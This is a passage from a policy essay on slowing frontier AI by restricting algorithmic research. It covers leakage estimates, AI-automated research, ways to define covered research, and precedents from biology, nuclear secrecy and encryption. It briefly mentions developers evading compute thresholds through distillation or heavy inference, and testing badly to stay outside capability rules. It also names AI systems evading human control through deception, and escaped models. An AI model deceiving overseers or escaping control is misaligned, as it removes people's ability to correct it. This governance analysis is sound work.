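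If 30% of the world's research is out of reach and continues as before, total effort is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, and its square root is 0.61. This gives a g of about 1.95 and a T of about 6.9 years. The ban adds about nine years to T without leakage and 2.7 years with it.

The 10% comes from Scher, who guessed that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level and called the figure speculative. He was considering an international ban, possibly with prison sentences, so a licence or a duty to report would reduce effort far less. The 30% is arbitrary. The square root is also a guess, but there is good reason to expect something like it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. The table changes one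 assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | T without the ban | T with no leakage | T with 30% out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 13.3 years | 6.9 years |
| g starts at 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| g starts at 60 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Restricted research falls only to 50% | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Restricted research falls to 1% | 4.2 | 42 | 7.6 |
| ln(g) varies directly with effort | 4.2 | 42 | 11.3 |
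| ln(g) varies with the fourth root of effort | 4.2 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

With 30% of research out of reach, stricter enforcement at home can add only a little to T. Cutting restricted research from 10% to 1% adds about eight months, and even a perfect ban would raise T to only 7.7 years. Bringing in more countries would help more. If only 10% of research were out of reach, T would be 9.6 years even with the original, weaker enforcement. Researchers might also move abroad. If half of the work that the ban stopped restarted there, T would fall to 5.1 years, and the ban would have added less than a year.

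The ban multiplies T by a fixed factor, about 1.6 with 30% leakage. It therefore adds less time when progress is faster, which is when a government would need that time most. At g = 60, it adds less than nine months.

All of this assumes that the limit on training compute holds everywhere, including in countries without the research ban. A country bound by neither could train the dangerous model at 10^26 FLOP straight away. Limits on chip exports might prevent that, but Barnett doubts that they would hinder research much, since rival states probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

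### When AI does the research

The illustration assumes that people supply the research effort, which is becoming less true. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, based on staff interviews and internal data. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an internal index of test scores. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its results omits the evidence. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

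The index comes from one company, and most of its tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, which may make AI look more capable than it is. There are weaker signs elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already passed it.

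If ln(g) rose by the same factor of 1.9, a g of 3 would become about 8 and T would drop from 4.2 years to 2.2. The true effect on methods may be larger, because compute growth did not speed up, so the whole acceleration had to come from methods and data.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it to continue. They forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team in the world. Others think that compute will hold it back, because even a million automated researchers need chips to run their experiments. Trammell adds that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula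 in which extra researchers can only partly make up for missing compute. Under one plausible setting, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress at most about 30-fold. Even that limit would do little to reassure a regulator, because a 30-fold speedup would shorten 4.2 years to about seven weeks.

Automation also weakens the ban. Criminal penalties may scare most human researchers into changing jobs, but they don't deter a program. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so a model that can do research would let a small group abroad, or a secret one at home, replace much of the effort that the ban had removed. If AI quadruples research effort everywhere except where the ban applies, and 30% of research is out of reach, T is 3.7 years, compared with 2.1 with no ban. The ban then adds 1.6 years to T instead of 2.7.

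This makes the use of AI for frontier research an attractive target for regulation. The strongest models for this research currently belong to a few large companies that a regulator can identify. Once such a model leaks or its developer publishes the weights, the regulator would have to search for it on small clusters anywhere in the world.

### What a delay is worth

Extra years lower the risk only if people use them well. Safety researchers could find better ways to align and monitor models, companies could secure their model weights, and governments could set up competent regulators. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. However, a ban that also covered safety research would slow the work that makes the extra time useful.

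A delay reduces long-term risk only if the benefit of the extra time outweighs any harm from changing who leads AI development. Suppose, as an invented rate, that each year of delay cuts the remaining risk of eventual catastrophe by 5%. The 2.7-year delay in the illustration would then lower the risk by about 13%, and the nine-year delay without leakage would lower it by about 37%. If the delay also let less careful developers take the lead, and their models were 15% more likely to cause a catastrophe, the gain from the shorter delay would disappear.

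Researchers disagree about how likely a rival is to take the lead. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that a state that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and so wants restraint that other states can verify. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing is also dangerous because the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of what it built. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would lose less by slowing down than supporters of racing fear. But China's intentions can change quickly, and the less careful developer might be in another country.

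Delay also postpones benefits. Rendall and colleagues mention an end to much scarcity and better monitoring of arms control agreements, though they don't consider these certain. Advanced AI might also speed up medical research, and patients who die during the delay would not get the resulting treatments. Barnett acknowledged this drawback in his 2025 paper but thought some loss of speed was probably worth it. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low, or who expects safety research to make little progress in the extra time, can reasonably disagree.

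A further danger is that models could leap ahead faster than anyone could test them when the limits end. If developers kept buying chips so that their available compute still grew fivefold a year, they could train with 125 times as much compute on the day a three-year limit expired. Methods would also have improved by a factor of 27 at g = 3. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some new methods that looked unpromising in small experiments would work far better at scale. A ban on research would shrink this jump. With 30% leakage, methods would improve by a factor of about 7 over the three years instead of 27. A government could shrink the jump further by controlling the supply of chips and raising the limit in steps.

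### Losing the option to stop

A government not yet convinced of the danger may still want to be able to act later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes how it could lose that ability. Chips could spread until nobody can find enough of them, or developers could learn to train one model across many small clusters. Someone could build or release a dangerous model, and nobody could then prove that every copy was gone. Voters and businesses might also come to depend on AI so heavily that restraint becomes politically impossible.

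Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because published methods stay available. If progress continues, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would then be unworkable. One H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year at its rated speed. By the formula, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP could be trained on one H100 in a year after roughly 7.4 years if the compute needed falls threefold annually (g = 3), or about 3.5 years if it falls tenfold (g = 10). Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require at least some limits on research.

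He admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. Sceptics can reply that an unknown deadline would justify restriction at any date, including one that is far too early or already too late. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics who doubt that laboratory progress will change the world so quickly, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they matter. If those steps take decades, governments will have time to respond to real harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor's defences downstream of the model may be enough. This reply works better for economic change than for a stolen or escaped model, which would not have to go through procurement.

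McGinnis's 2010 objection also applies here, because a state that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to preserve an option it will never use. Barnett answers that leaders may accept intrusive inspections once they are frightened enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons.

Most of what he recommends for now is much milder than a ban. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protect whistleblowers. A government could do all of this before deciding whether to restrict research, and the reports would help it measure g. But methods would keep improving in the meantime, so the later it decided, the lower it would have to set a limit on compute.

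## Defining the research a rule covers

A rule meant to slow algorithmic progress has to define the research it restricts, but the people who most want such a rule have mostly not offered a definition. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions but does not choose which research to restrict. Barnett wants narrow limits on work that increases general AI capabilities, but leaves their exact scope to others.

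Drafters can define the research a rule covers by training compute, subject matter, the capability sought, the researcher's purpose or the size of the organisation. Each is a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly, and developers can game a proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

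### Training compute

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set three thresholds:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight. Above that, a state must report the run in advance and hand over the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only techniques from an official whitelist.
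- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all new training runs, apart from exceptions that the agreement's technical body authorises.

Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the upper limit.

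A compute threshold covers large training runs, and developers can work out beforehand whether they will cross it. But it misses most earlier research. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied took less than 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the draft's lowest threshold. Researchers could still invent a method on a few chips, but the whitelist partly makes up for this because nobody could legally use the method in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approved it.

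A developer can also stay under a threshold and still build a model as capable as one above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to do this. Using an existing model to help train a new one can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten, and enlarging a trained model instead of starting again can save 20 to 76%. The biggest saving comes from using more compute for inference, which means running the model. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than would normally be optimal can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26, though each answer would take far more compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference.

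How to count training compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or compute used in a failed experiment that added nothing to the model. They also ask whether a small model should be covered if a covered model generated its design. A drafter can answer these questions, but two jurisdictions may answer them differently, and companies will look for the most favourable reading.

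### Subject matter

A list of restricted subjects can reach small experiments that a compute threshold misses. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
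- decentralised training that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last three are on the list because they would weaken the limit on compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that such limits often assume frontier training needs large, detectable clusters, and that decentralised training weakens this assumption. Efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

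Under the draft, an international Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue if the state monitored it and let the division review it. States would have to stop prohibited work and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft does not specify which activities belong in each class. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

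The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a companion treaty with a broader *Article VIII*.

| Subject | Version published with the book | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capabilities or efficiency | Significant gains toward superintelligence, or dramatic savings in compute |
| Decentralised training | All of it, plus training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds |
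| Paradigms beyond machine learning | All research into them | Only work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip fabrication and design | Restricted | Restricted |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general capabilities toward superintelligence |

The MIRI draft still covers other paradigms but no longer restricts all research into them. Read literally, the book's version would cover a historian of computing who improved a 1980s expert system and an engineer who made a chatbot cheaper to run. The MIRI draft would restrict neither of them, nor most work in medicine and robotics, so a government would find it much easier to accept.

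The narrower wording also makes the boundary harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which surely counts as dramatic. But ten improvements of 20% each would give a factor of 6.2 if they compounded fully, and a developer could present each one as minor. New paradigms are a bigger problem because, according to the draft's commentary, they would probably need far less compute than today's methods, so they might fall below the training thresholds. Early work on a new paradigm would rarely look like a material advance, and by the time it did, the method might already work.

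A developer could also relabel general research as an application. For example, software engineering is a specific industrial task, but a model that excels at it can help build its successor.

In the United States, vague wording could also lead a court to strike down the rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research to stop its release would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect that whether such a scheme survives would depend partly on how specific it is.

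### The capability sought

A rule can instead cover any attempt to build a system that can do certain dangerous things, whatever the method or amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines a compute limit with a ban on developing human-level AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order named more specific dangers, including helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things, so adding safeguards would not exempt a model.

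*The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, an essay by a lawyer on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a law bans whatever AI leads to human extinction, nobody can prove a breach until extinction has happened. The law therefore has to apply earlier, to the conditions that make extinction possible. Nuclear agreements do this by setting thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The essay proposes similar thresholds for AI, perhaps for the ability to copy itself or acquire resources without human help, with liability regardless of intent.

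The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a prosecutor could not safely prove that a system meets that definition. But the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count FLOP. Article VIII has no numerical limit, so someone would still have to show that a small experiment materially advanced toward a system that does not exist. The lawyer's objection applies to that article almost unchanged.

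Precise capability thresholds would be easier to apply to a finished model than to research. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Even when a model is finished, tests can show that it has a skill but can't yet rule one out. A developer could therefore stay outside the definition by testing badly, or by stopping just short of a threshold and leaving a customer to do the final fine-tuning.

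California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how lawmakers may respond to this uncertainty. An early version covered any model that one could reasonably expect to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if better algorithms allowed developers to train it with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with one that limited coverage to models costing more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded capable models trained for less.

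A rule could also restrict the training data that gives a model a capability. Scher gives the example of an agreement that would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. An inspector could check the share of code before training began, but the limit would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

### The researcher's purpose

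Under a purpose test, whether a rule covers research depends on why someone is doing it. The test could cover a small group that openly tries to build superintelligence with a few chips, before the group has a model to test. Courts often judge intent, and evidence such as emails, funding applications and business plans may be easier to interpret than an algorithm. Purpose can also be grounds for an exemption. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

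A test based on the purpose of research misses advances made by accident, including those by researchers who were sincerely pursuing something else. The same project may also serve several purposes, such as improving safety, meeting customers' needs and developing the next model. A developer can avoid the test by stating a different purpose in its project proposal, and its staff may even believe that description. Purpose is more useful for setting the penalty once another test has established that the work was restricted. Someone who deliberately evaded a rule deserves a harsher penalty than someone who found a better training method by accident.

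### The size of the organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers based on their annual spending on AI research or compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Once a company is covered, a regulator can examine all its relevant activities, including how it protects unpublished methods and uses models internally, without first deciding which model is dangerous.

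A test based on a developer's spending can cover capable models that a compute threshold would miss. OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model, in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it.

The same test would leave out universities and small companies, even though many important methods began with experiments they could afford. It would also leave out most independent evaluators. A large developer could move a project to a subsidiary or pay a university to do it, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together and cover research they fund elsewhere. The test would also cover a lot of harmless work, because a company that trains a frontier model may also study traffic or weather.

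### When one study advances both safety and capability

The hardest cases are studies that make AI both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it toward the ones they prefer. Pistillo and Villalobos list this among the ways to align models with human preferences. They also describe a closely related practice, training models to follow instructions, as essential for bringing out their capabilities. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways, but it is also a better product and research assistant.

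Other safety work also overlaps with capabilities research. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, partly to detect deception. If they find that some of those calculations are useless, an engineer can remove them and train the next model faster. Evaluators have to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn how dangerous it is, and customers can use the same techniques.

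Reviewing a study at the start doesn't solve this because, as Scher notes, the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A reviewer knows more after the study, but by then the researchers have learned the faster training method and can't unlearn it.

Article VIII exempts specific applications but has no exemption for safety research. The draft agreement allows exceptions to its training limits for safety evaluations, but a safety study that greatly improved general-purpose training would still be restricted. If the Research Controls division classed such a study as prohibited, the agreement would stop some of the work that is supposed to make the delay worthwhile.

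A full exemption for safety research would have the opposite problem, because companies could label much of their ordinary research as alignment. In the earlier rough illustration of leakage, a worldwide ban on research made a compute limit last 13.3 years. A safety exemption that let a tenth of the covered research on methods continue would cut that to 9.6 years. If 30% of the world's research were already out of reach, the same exemption would only cut the time from 6.9 years to 6.4. A generous exemption would therefore shorten the limit less under a single country's rule than under a worldwide treaty.

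The draft's controlled category is probably the best place for mixed research. Researchers could study existing models under monitoring but would not be allowed to train a more capable one. If they accidentally found a faster training method, they could report it through the secure channel that the draft requires each state to set up for such discoveries. A reviewer would then ask whether the result would help someone who only wanted a more capable general model. If so, the researchers could publish the safety findings and withhold the training method.

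Sometimes this separation would fail because explaining how the model works would also show how to build a better one. Secrecy would then keep the finding from other safety researchers, including those best placed to notice a mistake. If rival developers were likely to find the same method within a few months, the harm to safety research from withholding it might outweigh the benefit of the delay.

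### Five cases

The table applies a simple version of each definition. The compute rule covers training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the subject rule is Article VIII of the MIRI draft. The capability rule covers attempts to obtain a model that can automate AI research or help make a biological weapon. The purpose rule covers work meant to make general-purpose AI more capable. The organisation rule covers all AI research at companies that spend over $1 billion a year on it. The cases and the spending limit are invented.

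| Case | Compute | Subject | Capability | Purpose | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university team uses 10^20 FLOP to develop an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) that halves the compute needed for training. | No | Probably, if halving is "dramatic" | No | Yes | No |
| A large developer's safety team studies an existing model and discovers how to train the next one 30% faster. | No | Perhaps, once the team makes the discovery | No | No | Yes |
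| A hospital group uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model that finds tumours in scans. | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A start-up uses a known method and 10^21 FLOP to compress an open model that can automate AI research into a small one. | No | Probably not, as the method is not new | Yes | Probably not, if it only wants lower costs | No |
| A non-profit fine-tunes an unreleased model with 10^20 FLOP to test whether it can help make a biological weapon. | No | No | Yes, read literally | No | No |

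Of these cases, the optimiser matters most for long-term risk because everyone who trains a model could use it. The compute rule doesn't cover it, although the draft's whitelist would keep it out of larger runs. The book's version of Article VIII would cover it without any argument about what "dramatic" means. The organisation rule covers the interpretability study only because of who employs the team, and a university could do the same work freely.

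The hospital's model is the clearest false positive. The MIRI draft addresses such cases by allowing exceptions for medical technology, including a presumption of approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Compression is easy to overlook because it may involve no new research. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that people can increasingly run compressed models on hardware they control. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for compute savings of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model. The start-up's 10^21 FLOP would then count as 10^22, exactly at the threshold, and a slightly larger run would need approval. Counting all the compute that went into the original model would catch every compressed copy, but also many small, harmless models trained on its output.

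The last case shows why a capability rule needs an exception for testers. Fine-tuning a model to measure a capability may produce a version that can do what the original could not, so distinguishing between measuring a capability and creating one isn't enough. The exception should also require the non-profit to guard or delete that version.

A drafter will probably have to combine several definitions. A rule that applies to large developers as organisations would cover the interpretability study, and a short list of subjects would cover the optimiser. A compute threshold adjusted for reuse would cover larger compression projects, but some dangerous ones could still fall below it, as the start-up's run shows. The subject list is the most intrusive part, because it would apply to a university team whose experiments ran for a few hours on one eight-chip server.

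## Learning from earlier limits on experiments and publication

Scientists and governments have restricted small university experiments because they feared epidemics or weapons, or thought the work immoral. They have also tried to stop researchers from publishing existing findings. Responses ranged from near-universal compliance to a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff.

### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

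In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In July 1974 American researchers led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The researchers feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread. No law backed the request, but Western researchers mostly seem to have complied.

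The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that rose with the risk. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American academic biology, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976. A university that took NIH money for this kind of work had to apply the guidelines to all of it, including privately funded projects. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces administrative requirements for low-risk research.

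Compliance was easy because the field was small, the request was narrow, the people making it were giving up their own experiments, and nobody was about to lose a market to a competitor. The main exception was the Soviet Union, whose scientists kept working on recombinant DNA during the pause.

The pause's effect on risk is harder to judge. Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic, but most biologists later decided that the early fears had been exaggerated, so the pause may have prevented little. Its main benefit was probably that laboratories agreed on precautions before thousands of them adopted the technique.

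### Limits attached to public money

Gain-of-function research on pathogens led to a longer dispute. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused some experiments on H5N1 bird flu. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked everyone else doing such work to pause voluntarily. In December 2017, it lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals one at a time.

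The government could enforce this pause only on researchers who wanted its funding. Nobody knows whether it lowered the risk of a pandemic. The accidents it was meant to prevent are rare, so three years without one would have been likely even without the pause.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), went further. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and covers work that would "seek or achieve" any of them. Someone drafting rules for AI research could borrow that phrase, because it covers both a scientist who intends the result and one who gets it by accident. The definition also requires that the work could have "significant societal consequences", a term the order does not define.

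Its terms for foreign laboratories rely on American money:

- Federal agencies must stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries whose oversight falls short of American standards.
- They must also stop funding other life-science research in those places if it could reasonably threaten public health, public safety or security.
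- Everyone who receives a federal life-science grant or contract must certify that they do not run, join or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's policies.
- A violation by one researcher can count against the whole institution, which may lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for new life-science grants.

The certification reaches further than the funding cuts because it also covers foreign projects that the US government does not fund. An American university could lose its grants over a foreign partnership even if a private donor paid for it. But a foreign laboratory with its own money and no American partners can ignore the order.

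The order gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy. They published it in July 2026, about ten months late. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports in *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* that the government will not fund seven kinds of research, and that an independent committee will review any project that might fall into one of them. The rules appear to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier policy focused on those that could cause a pandemic. They also bar funding for "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. No laboratory has yet made such microbes. Congress would have to pass a law to limit privately funded research.

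The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. Critics have some support so far, since forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) also reports a worry that stopping carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

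The suspensions show that a funder can stop work quickly even while the definition is in dispute. Because the definition is vague, the tuberculosis researchers have to wait while officials decide what it means. Suspending funding for AI research would affect universities much more than frontier developers, which pay for most of their own research.

### What the stem-cell limits did to American research

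The best measurements of a funding limit's effects come from research on human embryonic stem cells, where the objection was moral. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) but not on new ones. Many of the existing lines were of little use for treating patients because mouse cells had contaminated them. States and private donors could still fund any research that state law allowed.

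In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost because of this policy. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them, as a measure of the research built on them. Because science was growing faster in other countries regardless of the policy, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, as a comparison. Both fields had taken off in the United States in 1998 and biologists thought them about equally important, but no new policy affected RNA interference. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

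American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. The average shortfall over the period after 2001 was 41%. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

Recovery depended on whether an institution could find other money. The 25 top-ranked American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average, but had almost fully recovered from 2004 on. Other American institutions lost 46% and only partly recovered. Harvard's stem-cell institute had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything federally funded. The first state grants went out in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

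Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell significantly only in 2001, while the number by Americans alone fell much more. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had looser rules, so a partner there could work with new cell lines while the American did complementary work at home. Furman and colleagues concluded that international networks can reduce the effect of one country's policy.

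This is evidence of leakage, but it does not measure how much research moved. The study compares American output with output elsewhere, so either growth abroad or a fall at home would widen the gap. Citations are also an imperfect measure, and uncertainty before the policy may have caused some of the early decline. When the team used other stem-cell research for comparison, only the drop in 2002 and 2003 was significant, but they distrusted that comparison because researchers could easily switch between the two kinds of stem cell.

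The numbers still provide a check on the earlier illustration of leakage, which assumed that a ban would cut restricted AI research to 10% of its former level. Suppose a rule had only the average stem-cell effect, cutting research to 59%, with 30% of the world's research out of reach. The limit on training compute would last about 5.0 years instead of 4.2, a gain of roughly nine months. A ban with criminal penalties should reduce research more than a funding condition does. But if researchers adapted within a few years, as they did after 2001, even nine months would be an overestimate.

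The 2025 order on pathogens blocks one way stem-cell researchers adapted, which was to join projects abroad. In 2003, an American scientist could join a stem-cell project in Singapore without endangering the university's other grants. Under the new certification, a biologist who joins a prohibited project abroad puts the university's other grants at risk.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and broke it for about two decades. Its Biopreparat programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and worked on turning anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus into weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

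The treaty's definition depends on purpose. A state may grow dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine but not to arm a missile, and much of the equipment is the same. Biopreparat used this overlap by posing as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. One clue for outsiders came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them.

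The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty did little to restrain the Soviet Union. It may still have discouraged other states, and it made these weapons disreputable enough that the Soviet Union had to hide them. For AI, the case is a warning about states in particular. A government that has signed a treaty can still staff a secret laboratory with people who have security clearances, forbid them to travel and pay them well.

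### Secrecy in nuclear physics

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back several papers, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote an official history suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is a rare case in which withholding one paper may have delayed a dangerous technology by years, and it depended on a German error that nobody could have planned.

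The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy the rule. In the United States, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who worked it out from public sources.

The government has seldom defended this doctrine in court, partly because a trial could reveal the secret. The one direct test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication. A newspaper then printed a letter with the key information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

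Nuclear secrecy delayed other states more than it stopped them. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. No terrorist group is known to have one, but secrecy is not the only reason. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires a large plant. There is no such obstacle to using a published AI method that works on a few chips. If a method is useful only in a large training run, the need for many chips could be a similar obstacle.

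### Encryption in court

The United States also tried to control cryptography. From the 1950s it classed encryption as a munition, so sending an encryption program abroad required a licence. By the 1990s banks and online shops needed strong encryption too, and people could write it on ordinary computers.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in a program less than four printed pages long. The State Department told him he needed a licence to "export" either one, and posting to an internet group that foreigners could read counted as export. After he sued in 1995, the department let him publish the paper but not the program. Under later rules, anyone could send encryption code abroad in a printed book but needed a licence to send the same text on a floppy disk.

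In May 1999 three judges of a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) reasoned in steps:

1. Programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run. Cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations.
2. It is therefore speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free expression. A text does not lose that protection because a computer can also act on it.
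3. A rule that makes people get permission before they publish is a prior restraint. For a licensing scheme of this kind to survive, the official must decide within a short fixed time, the courts must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must carry the burden of proof.
4. The export rules failed. Officials judged each case by whether it suited national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days, but the limit disappeared if they referred the case to the president, and an applicant could not appeal to a court.

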